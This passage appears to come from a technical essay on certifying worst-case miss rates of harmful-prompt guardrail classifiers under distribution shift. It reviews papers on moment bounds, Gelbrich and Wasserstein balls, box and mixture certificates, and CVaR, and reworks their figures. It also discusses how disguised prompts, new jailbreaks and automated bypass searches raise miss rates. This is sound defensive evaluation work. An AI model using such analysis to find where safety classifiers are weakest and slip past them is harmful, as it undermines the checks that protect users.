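The standard deviation counts logits far above the mean the same way as logits far below it. Suppose half of the harmful prompts have a logit of 3 and half have a logit of 5. The mean is 4, the standard deviation is 1, and the worst-case failure rate at a threshold of 0 is 5.9%. If the second half had a logit of 20 instead of 5, the classifier would be at least as good, but the standard deviation would rise to 8.5 and the worst-case failure rate to 35%.

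The evaluator can avoid this by capping the logits, for example by counting every logit above 5 as 5. A cap above the threshold doesn't change any verdict, so Cantelli's inequality still bounds the miss rate. The ambiguity set changes, though, because it now fixes the mean and standard deviation of the capped logits.

Choosing how low to set the cap means making an assumption about the shift. In the extreme case, the evaluator counts every miss as *t* and every caught prompt as a value just above *t*. These values show only whether each prompt was caught, and the bound equals the tested miss rate *p*. Fixing their mean fixes the miss rate, so the calculation excludes the changes in miss rate it was meant to cover.

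Capping also lets the evaluator account for sampling error. No finite test can bound the mean of an unbounded score without an assumption about its tails, because a few prompts too rare to appear in the test could have enormous negative logits. If the evaluator caps all logits to between 0 and 5, the two inequalities that Weber and colleagues used for the Hellinger bound apply. For 3,000 prompts whose capped logits have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, these inequalities put the true mean above 3.88 and the true standard deviation below 1.25 with 95% confidence. Using these limits in place of the sample values raises the worst-case failure rate from 5.9% to 9.4%.

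### When the mean and spread are uncertain

A moment set allows a distribution's shape to change but not its mean. That is a strange assumption for a safety classifier, because a growing share of disguised prompts would lower the average logit. Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues (2021) add in *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* that even without a shift, a moment set built from data excludes the true distribution, because the estimated mean and covariance are never exactly right.

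Their solution is to put a ball around the estimated pair. They measure the distance between two pairs of mean and covariance with the Gelbrich distance,

$$G = \sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big[\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_2^{1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_2^{1/2})^{1/2}\big]},$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single number, such as the logit, it simplifies to √((*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²). The Gelbrich ball of radius ρ contains every distribution whose mean and covariance lie within ρ of the estimates. It is a collection of moment sets, one for each admissible pair.

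Nguyen and colleagues work on investment portfolios and state their formula for value-at-risk, the loss that an investor exceeds with probability β. Applied to a linear classifier, with the shortfall below the threshold as the loss and the miss rate as β, the formula becomes

$$\alpha s + \rho\|w\|\sqrt{1+\alpha^2} = m-t, \qquad R = \frac{1}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

The evaluator solves the first equation for α, which replaces κ in Cantelli's bound. At ρ = 0, the two are equal. The solution has a closed form,

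$$R = \cos^2\!\left(\arctan\kappa - \arcsin\frac{\rho\|w\|}{\sqrt{(m-t)^2+s^2}}\right),$$

as long as ρ‖*w*‖ is less than *m* − *t*. From there on, the ball includes distributions whose average harmful prompt is at the threshold, and *R* is 100%.

If the weights in the earlier example (mean 3, standard deviation 1, threshold 0) have a Euclidean norm of 10, the worst-case miss rate is 10% at radius 0, 12% at 0.01, 21% at 0.05 and 36% at 0.1. At a radius of 0.1, the worst pair has a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.8, and the increased spread raises the miss rate more than the lower mean does. The miss rate still rises if we assume a normal distribution, from 0.13% with the tested pair to 9.1% with the worst pair.

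The radius has the same units as distance between hidden states and is hard to interpret for the reasons already described for Wasserstein balls. Nguyen and colleagues show that the Gelbrich ball contains the type-2 Wasserstein ball of the same radius, so its worst case is an upper bound on the Wasserstein ball's worst case, and that the two distances are equal for normal distributions. The Gelbrich calculation needs only *m*, *s* and the norm of the weights, while the Wasserstein calculation needs every prompt's distance to the boundary.

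Whether a distribution belongs to the set depends only on its mean and covariance. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a control engineering paper, notes that the set therefore includes distributions with unbounded support, such as the normal distribution. For a classifier, the bound therefore covers hidden states that no test prompt could produce. After a test without misses, Cantelli's bound is still above zero unless all the logits are identical, and the Gelbrich bound is above zero at any positive radius.

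Nguyen and colleagues prove that the radius needed to cover sampling error can shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of test prompts, if the distribution's tails are no heavier than those of a normal curve. This rate does not worsen with the number of dimensions, whereas a Wasserstein radius has to shrink far more slowly in high dimensions. But the constants that multiply this rate depend on the true distribution, which is unknown, so an evaluator can't use the result to calculate a radius. Covering the distribution shift as well requires a larger radius.

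### A box and a mixture around harmful prompts

Kezins and colleagues also study the last hidden state, but they describe harmful prompts with fitted regions and curves instead of moments. They trained three guardrails on the safety dataset AEGIS 2.0, one each from the small language models BERT and GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3.1-8B. To define harm, they ran 10,000 toxic examples from the ToxiGen dataset through each guardrail and recorded the hidden states.

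Their first certificate is the box mentioned earlier, drawn around these points. Each coordinate contributes separately to the weighted sum, so the lowest logit in the box is always at one corner:

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

Here *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the lower and upper limits of coordinate *i*. The worst corner takes the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where the weight is negative. With weights (2, −1), *b* = 1, a first coordinate between 1 and 3, and a second between 0 and 4, the lowest logit is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, which gives a score of 0.27. If the score at the worst corner is above the threshold, so is the score at every other point in the box.

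Before drawing a box, they rotated the coordinates to follow the main directions of the data, which made the box tighter. Rotating the weights the same way leaves every logit unchanged. They also tried several smaller boxes, each around a cluster of similar prompts.

The second certificate fits a mixture of *K* normal distributions to the hidden states. Each component produces normal logits, so the share of harmful prompts above the threshold is

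$$\sum_{c=1}^{K}\pi_c\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-m_c}{s_c}\right)\right],$$

where π_c is the component's weight, *m*_c and *s*_c are the mean and standard deviation of its logits, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kezins and colleagues call this share the certified coverage.

They used two thresholds. The optimal one maximizes the sum of the detection rate and the share of benign examples passed. The pessimistic one equals the lowest score of any harmful example in a test of 100 harmful and 100 benign examples. The miss and false-alarm rates below follow from the accuracy and recall they report for this test.

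| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Misses / false alarms | 14% / 6% | 15% / 25% | 0% / 3% |
| Certified coverage | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Misses / false alarms | 0% / 59% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 3% |
| Certified coverage | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
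| Failing point found with one box / several boxes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |

Kezins and colleagues found at least one failing point for every classifier at both thresholds, whether they used one box or several. Each single box encloses all 10,000 examples, and the lowest scores in the table are below the threshold, so the box must contain a failing point wherever its worst corner lies. Kezins and colleagues fairly present the low-scoring examples as confirmation that the failures are real, but an ordinary test had already found them.

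Even without such examples, a box would probably fail. The last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, contribute equally to the logit and each range over four standard deviations on either side of the mean, the logit at the worst corner is 4√4,096 = 256 standard deviations below its mean. A classifier could pass only if κ were above 256, at which point Cantelli's bound would already be about 0.0015%.

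The box can also leave out many harmful prompts. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 of the examples and checked them on the other 100. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of the unseen harmful examples, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%. They attribute the low figure to the wide spread of the model's representations of harm. The number of dimensions may explain much of it. In any one coordinate, a new example falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones with probability 2/9,901. If the model's 4,096 coordinates were independent, only about 44% of new examples would fall inside the box. For the standard version of GPT-2, with 768 coordinates, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the 83% reported.

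### What the two certificates assume

Kezins and colleagues don't use ambiguity sets, but their certificates can be interpreted in those terms. The box corresponds to the set of all distributions on a region. Its worst-case risk is 100% if any point in the region fails and 0% otherwise, so the answer is always yes or no. The mixture corresponds to a set of radius zero, which contains a single distribution. Its coverage is an ordinary success rate for a fitted model and doesn't account for a shift or a poor fit.

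The fit looks poor for two of the classifiers. The mixture implies that Llama-3.1-8B misses 20% of harmful examples at a threshold where it missed none of 100 in the test. If those 100 were a random sample of the same data, a true miss rate above 3% would be surprising. BERT's mixture implies that it misses 45%, but it missed only 14% in the test. The certificate also ranks GPT-2 first, although that model has by far the lowest AUC.

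BERT's mixture has only one component, so its moment bound can be worked out from the published figure. A normal distribution with 55% of its probability above the threshold has its mean 0.126 standard deviations above it. Fitting one normal distribution reproduces the mean and covariance of the data, so κ = 0.126 is also the right value for Cantelli's bound:

$$R = \frac{1}{1+0.126^2} \approx 98\%.$$

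The guaranteed coverage falls from 55% to less than 2%. In the distribution that attains this bound, 98% of the prompts score exactly at the threshold and the rest score eight standard deviations above the mean, which is hard to imagine in practice. Still, almost all of the 55% came from assuming a normal shape. At the pessimistic threshold, a coverage that rounds to 100% means that κ is at least 2.58, so the moment bound guarantees at least 87%, but the false-alarm rate is 59%.

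For a mixture, an evaluator could apply Cantelli's bound to each component and average the results using the weights π_c. This keeps each component's mean and spread fixed but lets its shape vary. The published coverage for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B combines three components in one number, so it doesn't give κ for each component.

Kezins and colleagues note that their certificates cover only the final layer, that harms missing from the 10,000 examples get no certificate, and that boxes fit worse as the number of dimensions grows. Estimating a full covariance matrix takes many more examples than dimensions, so for Llama-3.1-8B they ignored the correlations between coordinates, which they say may understate the spread. With 4,096 equal contributions and an average correlation of 0.01, for example, the true variance of the logit would be 42 times the one calculated without correlations. A moment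 bound avoids this problem because the standard deviation of the logits is a single number that the evaluator can compute directly.

### The average of the worst cases

A miss rate counts a prompt just below the threshold the same as one far below it. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level ε is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases, so it also measures how bad the failures are. For a linear score, the loss is again the shortfall below the threshold.

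Kuhn and colleagues show that, for linear losses over a moment set, the worst-case CVaR equals the worst-case value-at-risk. Both are √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations above the mean loss, which is two standard deviations when ε = 0.2. A classifier with κ = 2 therefore keeps its miss rate at or below 20% under every distribution in the set, and the same κ ensures that the average logit of its worst 20% of prompts never falls below the threshold.

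Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, extends this from the final layer to a whole network. The moment set now fixes the mean and covariance of the inputs. The method uses quadratic inequalities to describe the inputs, the neurons' activation functions and the safety requirement, with one matrix for each of the three. If a solver can choose the free entries so that the sum of the matrices has no positive eigenvalue, the network meets the requirement in terms of worst-case CVaR. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network may meet the requirement even if the solver finds no such choice.

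Kishida tested the method on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The network had 64 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and classified 98% of test images correctly. She set ε = 0.2 and drew inputs from six kinds of distribution, each with the mean and covariance of the images of the digit 6. For each input she recorded the margin, which is the score for "6" minus the highest score for any other digit. The last column below gives Cantelli's bound, calculated from the mean and standard deviation she reports for the margins.

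| Input distribution | Misclassified | Average margin of the worst 20% | Cantelli's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0% | 6.45 | 1.9% |
| Normal | 0.0% | 4.28 | 6.8% |
| Lognormal | 1.4% | 3.87 | 9.3% |
| Weibull | 1.5% | 3.83 | 8.7% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 3.94 | 11.8% |
| Student's *t* | 5.7% | −0.09 | 35.6% |

Inputs with the same mean and covariance produced margins with quite different means and spreads, because the network is not linear. Fixing the moments of the inputs therefore does not fix the moments of the logits, and an evaluator who has checked only one of these assumptions cannot rely on the other.

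Student's *t*, which has heavy tails, is the only distribution with a negative average margin in the worst 20%. Kishida interprets this as a tail failure that the mean and median hide. It also seems to conflict with the certificate, which should cover every distribution with these moments. This may be because the requirement compares "6" with every other digit separately, while the reported margin uses the highest-scoring other digit for each image and is therefore lower. (The printed requirement also has its sign reversed.) The sampled inputs may also have had a larger spread than the distribution they came from, which happens easily with heavy tails.

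Kishida advises choosing ε based on the share of bad cases users can tolerate, allowing for dataset size and errors in the mean and covariance, and then checking the CVaR on held-out data. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to certify.

The method is far from usable on a language-model guardrail. Its matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, plus one extra row, or 97 in total for the digits network. For Llama-3.1-8B, the outputs of the 32 layers alone would require more than 130,000 rows for a single token. Kishida lists extensions to residual and recurrent networks, but a language model's attention layers multiply computed quantities by each other, so the method doesn't directly apply to them.

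## Does the worst-case figure say more than the ordinary failure rate?

The formulas for divergence balls use only the tested miss rate *p* and the radius ρ, so two classifiers with the same *p* get the same worst case even if they behave differently. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove that, over a divergence ball, the classifier with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate. An evaluator choosing between two guardrails would therefore learn nothing from the worst case beyond what the test results had shown.

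### Why the ranking never changes

The proof begins with the reduction described earlier, in which all missed prompts share one weight and all caught prompts share another. Suppose guardrail A misses 1% of harmful prompts, guardrail B misses 2%, and the chi-square radius is 0.1. Raising A's miss rate to 4.1% uses the whole radius. Raising B's to 4.1% uses less than a quarter of it, because B's misses only have to become about twice as common, while A's have to become about four times as common. Using the whole radius raises B's miss rate to 6.4%. Hu and colleagues show that, for every convex *f*, the classifier with the higher ordinary miss rate also has the higher worst case, unless the radius is so large that both worst cases are 100%. The worst case then no longer distinguishes the two classifiers, although the ordinary test does.

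The result depends on the loss being 0 or 1. Guardrail C, from the earlier severity example, has an average severity of 0.0028 per harmful prompt. Guardrail D misses 1.4% of harmful prompts, all with severity 0.2, so it has the same average. But at a chi-square radius of 0.1, the worst-case average is 0.014 for C and 0.010 for D, because C's losses are more spread out.

Hu and colleagues mainly criticise robust training. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training against a divergence ball leads to the same decisions as ordinary training. With limited data, it amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. In all 12 of their comparisons on public datasets, robust training gave a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training, although some differences were tiny. Their theorem implies that the robustly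 trained classifiers also had higher worst-case error rates over the kind of ball used in their training.

### A pass mark

Hu and colleagues' theorem concerns comparisons between classifiers. The worst case can still help someone decide whether a single classifier is good enough. If the miss rate must stay below 3% and the evaluator assumes a chi-square radius of 0.1, guardrail A fails because its worst-case miss rate is 4.1%. A guardrail with an ordinary miss rate of 0.5% passes, since its worst-case rate is 2.7%.

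This is still a test of *p*, since solving the formula shows that a classifier passes if and only if its tested miss rate is below about 0.59%. But the formula derives that pass mark from an assumption about the shift, and without it the evaluator would have no reason to choose 0.59% over any other mark.

The ranking can also change when two classifiers face different shifts. Guardrail A has a worst case of 8.0% in a volatile setting with a radius of 0.5. Guardrail B has twice the tested miss rate, but its worst case is 5.1% in a stable setting with a radius of 0.05.

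### Same miss rate, different margins

Hu and colleagues' result doesn't cover Wasserstein balls, where the worst-case figure depends on each prompt's distance from the boundary as well as on the guardrail's verdict. Suppose two guardrails each miss 2 of 100 harmful prompts. Guardrail E is the one from the transport example, with five caught prompts within 0.5 of the boundary. The 98 prompts that guardrail F catches are all at a distance of 1.

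| Ambiguity set | Guardrail E | Guardrail F |
|---|---|---|
| None (tested miss rate) | 2% | 2% |
| Chi-square ball, ρ = 0.1 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Wasserstein ball, ρ = 0.01 | 6% | 3% |

With a Wasserstein ball, a guardrail with a lower miss rate can have a higher worst case. For example, a third guardrail that misses only one prompt, but catches ten others at a distance of 0.1 from it, has a lower miss rate than F but a higher worst case, at 11%.

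The comparison is fair only if the evaluator measures both guardrails' distances in the same units, such as words edited or movement in the embedding space of a separate model. If the distances come from an automated search for bypasses, the search must also work equally well on both.

### Letting only the mix of groups change

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the freedom that a divergence ball gives the adversary, who can make a missed prompt more common without affecting a nearly identical prompt that the classifier caught. Their remedy is to sort the data into groups and let only the groups' shares change. Writing *P*(*z*) for the tested share of group *z* and *p*_z for its miss rate, the worst case over a chi-square ball becomes

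$$R_{\text{group}} = p + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_z P(z)\,(p_z-p)^2},$$

as long as the radius is small enough that no group's share would have to fall below zero. The second square root is the standard deviation of the miss rate across groups.

In the blunt-and-disguised example, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points. A chi-square radius of 1.78 covers a shift in which disguised prompts grow to half of the traffic. At that radius, the group formula gives 3%, which is exactly the miss rate under that shift, while the unrestricted formula gives 14.3%. If another guardrail missed 1% of each kind of prompt, its group worst case would be 1% at every radius.

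Hu and colleagues' experiments include real cases in which the worst-case error rate changes the ranking of classifiers. On the adult dataset, with a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5 and the correct labels as groups, an ordinarily trained classifier had an error rate of 15.3% on the test data and 30.4% under the worst mix of labels. A classifier trained against changes in the mix had an error rate of 18.7% on the test data and 19.1% under the worst mix. Someone who looked only at the ordinary error rate would pick the first classifier, although its error rate could nearly double if the mix of labels changed.

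The lower bound comes from the stronger assumption that nothing changes within a group. Hu and colleagues let the user choose the groups. They suggest grouping data by label, sub-category, or time and place of collection, because data collected under the same conditions are likely to become more or less common together.

### The worst tenth of the traffic

A limit on the density ratio is easier to interpret than a chi-square radius when there are many groups or continuous attributes such as prompt length. Let *W* be the attributes whose distribution may shift, and let μ(*W*) be the miss rate among harmful prompts with those attributes. If no value of *W* can become more than 1/α times as common as it was in the tested traffic, the worst case is the average of μ(*W*) over the fraction α of that traffic where μ(*W*) is highest. This is the conditional value-at-risk from the previous section,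 applied to the miss rates of kinds of prompt instead of the losses on individual prompts.

Suppose 90% of harmful traffic consists of prompts with a miss rate of 0.5%, 8% of prompts with a miss rate of 5%, and 2% of prompts with a miss rate of 40%. The overall miss rate is 1.65%. The worst tenth of the traffic consists of the two harder kinds, and its miss rate is

$$\frac{0.02\times 40\% + 0.08\times 5\%}{0.10} = 12\%.$$

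If any individual prompt could become up to ten times as common, the worst case would be 10 × 1.65% = 16.5%. The worst case is lower when the adversary can only make whole kinds of prompt more common, because increasing the hardest kind also adds prompts that the classifier catches, which make up 60% of that kind.

| Worst fraction α | Only the mix of kinds can change | Any prompt can become more common |
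|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 5% | 19.0% | 33.0% |
| 2% | 40.0% | 82.5% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 100% |

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, also run the calculation in reverse. They set a limit on the loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst case stays within it. In the example, if the limit is a 5% miss rate, that size is about 26% of the tested traffic, so every mix of the three kinds at least that large stays within the limit. A smaller size would mean a more robust classifier.

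An equivalent formula avoids sorting the traffic:

$$R_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\;\mu(W)-\eta)\big]\Big\}.$$

The tightest bound comes from setting η to the miss rate at the edge of the worst fraction. In the example, η = 5% gives 5% + 10 × 0.02 × 35% = 12%. Any other value also gives a valid bound, but it may be looser. For instance, η = 0 gives 16.5%, the unrestricted figure.

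### What these sets protect against

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, interpret the worst case over a divergence ball as an average over the hardest part of the data. When the density ratio is bounded, that part has a fixed size α. For other divergences, the worst case mixes averages over parts of several sizes, and they say it is difficult to connect the ball's radius to a precise subpopulation size.

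For a pass-or-fail loss, dividing the worst-case failure rate by the tested failure rate *p* gives the density-ratio limit that would produce the same worst case. With *p* = 1% and a chi-square radius of 0.1, the worst case is 4.1 times the tested rate, so the equivalent limit is 4.1 and the bound holds for every subpopulation that makes up at least 24% of the traffic. The same radius covers smaller subpopulations when failures are rarer. With *p* = 0.1%, the worst case is 11 times the tested rate, and the bound holds for every subpopulation that makes up at least 9% of the traffic.

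Robust training reweights the training examples, which can make up for having few examples of a group but not for having none. Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on handwritten digits, with between 0% and 10% of the images replaced by typed ones, and measured the error on typed digits. When a tenth of the training images were typed, robust training cut the error from 2.1% to 0.6%. When none were typed, it cut the error only from 17.4% to 16.8%, and the error on the digit 6 rose.

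These gains are consistent with Hu and colleagues' theorem, which covers the worst case over every reweighting in a ball. Typed digits are one subpopulation, and a classifier can improve on them without improving that worst case.

### Choosing what may shift

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, study shifts that change the distribution of inputs but not how labels depend on them. Considering only these shifts lowers the worst case only if inputs do not fully determine their labels. For example, two patients with the same recorded symptoms may have different diseases, so the average loss for those symptoms lies between the extremes. If the inputs are whole prompts and each has one fixed correct label, the worst case is no lower than it would be with unrestricted shifts.

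A fixed guardrail always gives the same prompt the same verdict, and under a fixed policy the prompt usually has one correct label. The miss rate for an exact prompt is then either 0% or 100%. The worst fraction α includes as many missed prompts as will fit, so the result is again *p*/α. To learn more than the ordinary failure rate, the evaluator has to group prompts by shared attributes, such as language, harm category, length or style of disguise. Duchi and colleagues allow for this by treating everything else about the input as part of the outcome.

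The worst-case figure depends heavily on which attributes the evaluator uses to group prompts. If the evaluator in the example cannot tell the 2% of prompts with a miss rate of 40% from the 8% with a miss rate of 5%, they form one group with a miss rate of 12%. The worst tenth still has a miss rate of 12%, but the figure for the worst twentieth falls from 19% to 12%. It falls even though the classifier hasn't improved, because the coarser grouping leaves out a shift towards the hardest prompts, which can still happen.

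Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, add a way to hold some attributes fixed while others shift. A hospital might change how often its doctors order a blood test, for instance, without any change in its patients. The worst fraction α must then contain the fixed attributes *Z* in their original proportions, which means taking the worst fraction α separately for each value of *Z*. (They write 1 − α for the fraction that is α here.)

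Suppose half of the harmful prompts concern fraud and half concern weapons, and a tenth of each are disguised. The classifier misses 0.5% of the undisguised prompts, 2% of the disguised fraud prompts and 20% of the disguised weapons prompts. The worst twentieth of the traffic depends on what can change:

- If any prompt can become more common, the worst case is 31%.
- If only the mix of topics and disguises can change, it is 20%, because the worst twentieth consists entirely of disguised weapons prompts.
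- If the topics keep their shares and only the use of disguise can change, it is 11%, the average of 2% and 20%.

An evaluator might choose the third figure when a new disguise is spreading but there is no reason to expect people to switch from fraud to weapons. The formula is the same as before, except that the cut-off η becomes a function of *Z*:

$$R_\alpha = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\eta(Z) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max\big(0,\;\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z)\big)\Big].$$

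### Estimating the worst fraction without fooling oneself

A test records whether the classifier missed each prompt, but not the miss rate μ for prompts of that kind. If there are only a few kinds, each with many test prompts, the evaluator can estimate μ by counting the misses in each. If the three kinds in the main example supplied 9,000, 800 and 200 test prompts, and each kind's share is known, using Clopper-Pearson upper limits that hold jointly with 95% confidence raises the worst-tenth figure from 12% to about 15%. The upper limit for the unrestricted figure is 18.8%.

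Counting the misses in each group badly overstates the worst-case miss rate when the groups are small. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of every kind of prompt, and the evaluator divides 10,000 test prompts into 1,000 groups of ten. About 96 groups will contain a miss by chance. The hundred groups with the highest measured miss rates will therefore contain all the misses, and the worst tenth will appear to have a miss rate of 10%, the same as the unrestricted figure. If the evaluator instead picked the hundred groups using one set of prompts and measured them on fresh ones, the figure would be about 1%.

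Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator uses the same idea. It splits the data into several folds, sets one aside, and fits a machine-learning model to the others that predicts the chance of a miss from the attributes. A second model estimates the cut-off. With ℓ = 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and hats marking fitted values, each prompt in the remaining fold contributes

$$\hat\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(0,\;\hat\mu-\hat\eta) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu\ge\hat\eta\}\,(\ell-\hat\mu).$$

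The estimate is the average of these contributions across all folds. The last term is the debiasing correction, which replaces the predicted misses above the cut-off with the observed ones. If no attributes are held fixed and exactly a fraction α of the prompts lies above the cut-off, everything else cancels and the estimate is the observed miss rate among those prompts. For example, if the fitted model predicts a 12% miss rate for its worst 1,000 prompts out of 10,000, but the classifier missed 150 of those 1,000, the estimate is 15%.

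A fitted model that ranks the prompts badly will pick a tenth that isn't the worst, so the estimate will tend to be too low. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that models which smooth over rare, high-loss regions can underestimate the risk when the chosen fraction α is small. They prove that for large samples the estimate is approximately normal around the true worst case, which gives a confidence interval, but only if the errors of both fitted models shrink faster than *n*^(−1/3). The variance grows with 1/α², so small fractions need a lot of data.

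Li and colleagues dispute the proof and say the estimator does not appear to be debiased, because it treats the cut-off as a separate fitted quantity. Their own version recomputes the cut-off on the held-out fold. The proof may well have errors, but the objection to the estimator looks weaker. Raising the cut-off slightly adds the same amount to the first term for every prompt and subtracts 1/α times that amount for the fraction α of prompts above the cut-off, so the two changes cancel near the true cut-off. Both versions also have the same large-sample variance formula.

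### A test in two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from about 279,000 emergency visits to one hospital, and the evaluation used 10,000 held-out patients. They kept the distribution of demographics and disease fixed and let the pattern of laboratory tests shift. For each size of the worst fraction, they estimated the model's accuracy and recorded how many of its patients had received a test.

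They then compared the estimates with results from a second hospital, which had similar patients but ordered tests for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first hospital. In the first hospital's data, the worst 39% of patients also had a testing rate of 23%. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was roughly equal to the estimate for that 39% and well within its 95% confidence interval.

This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison that used the second hospital's testing rate to decide which fraction to look at. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be about 98% accurate. A miss rate would have been based on about 210 septic patients, and the worst tenth of them would be 21 people.

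The method also showed when the model performed badly. In smaller worst fractions, whether a patient had been tested was less predictive of sepsis, so the researchers expect the model to do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. A guardrail developer could similarly read the prompts in the worst tenth to see what they have in common. A single worst-case figure computed from *p* and ρ doesn't allow this, because it doesn't identify particular prompts.

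### Later evaluations

Li and colleagues compared four image classifiers that identify land use from satellite photographs. On images from 2013 and earlier, all four were about 60% accurate, and DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. The researchers then estimated the average loss over the worst subpopulations, defined by attributes such as location, year and cloud cover. By this measure, CLIP WiSE-FT was clearly the most robust.

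Images from 2016 to 2018 supported that choice:

| Model | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

An evaluator who picked the model with the lowest average loss would have picked the one that was least accurate on the later images. However, Hu and colleagues' result doesn't apply to the worst-case estimates, which used cross-entropy, a loss that also penalises confident mistakes more heavily. An unrestricted worst case might have favoured the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of attributes contributed. Li and colleagues had also included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work suggested it was robust.

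*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found that none of the methods it tested on medical data did consistently better than ordinary training on the patient group where the model performed worst. Some groups were small and had few of the events the models were supposed to predict, so the estimates were imprecise and real differences were hard to detect. A guardrail evaluator would have the same problem with a rare language or an unusual disguise, because the groups most likely to have high miss rates may also have the fewest test prompts.

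## How large should the ambiguity set be?

The test sample determines a radius for sampling error, because it shows how much samples from one source vary, but it cannot determine a radius for future shift. The same test results are compatible with a deployment that matches the test and with one full of new jailbreaks.

### A radius for sampling error

For a test with no misses, the likelihood ambiguity set needs a radius of ln(1/δ)/*n*. At 95% confidence, that is 0.001 for 3,000 prompts and 0.0001 for 30,000.

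A Wasserstein ball around the sample shrinks far more slowly. Kuhn and colleagues show in their 2019 tutorial that a type-1 ball contains the source with probability at least 1 − η once its radius exceeds

$$\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\eta)}{c_2 N}\right)^{1/m}.$$

Here *N* is the sample size, *m* > 2 is the number of dimensions, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. The result holds for large samples from distributions with light tails. Halving the radius requires 2ᵐ times as much data, or 1,024 times in ten dimensions. For the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state, the factor has more than 1,200 digits. Kuhn and colleagues say this rate is essentially the best possible.

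They also point out that a valid bound doesn't require the ball to contain the source, and that much smaller radii often suffice. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes one such rule for training, which only requires the ball to contain some distribution that leads to parameters compatible with the true source. The two-step certificate avoids the problem by estimating one number, the miss rate, instead of a whole distribution.

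A confidence level attached to a radius refers to the distribution the test prompts were drawn from. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) warns that this interpretation may become meaningless if the nominal distribution is wrong, as it is assumed to be under distribution shift. A radius that shrinks to zero as the test set grows is appropriate for sampling error but not for shift, because adding test prompts from the same source doesn't reduce the shift.

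Underestimating the shift is worse than overestimating it, because the bound may be false if the set is too small. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in training. Once the assumed radius exceeds the true shift, the set covers the target distribution, and enlarging it further only adds pessimism.

### Radii from past shifts

An evaluator with several dated test sets can measure how far apart they are and assume that the next shift will be no larger. Test sets from separate sources, such as two red-teaming firms, also work. Heinlein and colleagues similarly chose the smallest ball that covered 25 candidate distributions. They suggest generating such candidates by bootstrapping, but resampling one test set reproduces only its sampling error.

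Two sets of 3,000 prompts may have no prompt in common, so the evaluator has to sort the prompts into categories and compare the categories' shares. This ignores changes within a category, which makes the measured distance too small. Very fine categories can make it too large. If two samples of 3,000 come from the same source, chance alone gives a chi-square divergence of about 0.006 with ten equal categories and more than 0.2 with three hundred.

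If past and future changes are exchangeable, the chance that the next change exceeds the largest of *n* earlier ones is at most 1/(*n* + 1). Getting this down to 5% requires 20 test sets, which give 19 changes. A developer with four quarterly sets has only three changes, so the chance that the next one is larger is up to 25%. Attackers who adapt to the classifier also make exchangeability doubtful. A common response is to multiply past shifts by a safety factor, but the developer then has to assume the size of that factor. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) describes anchor regression as using this approach.

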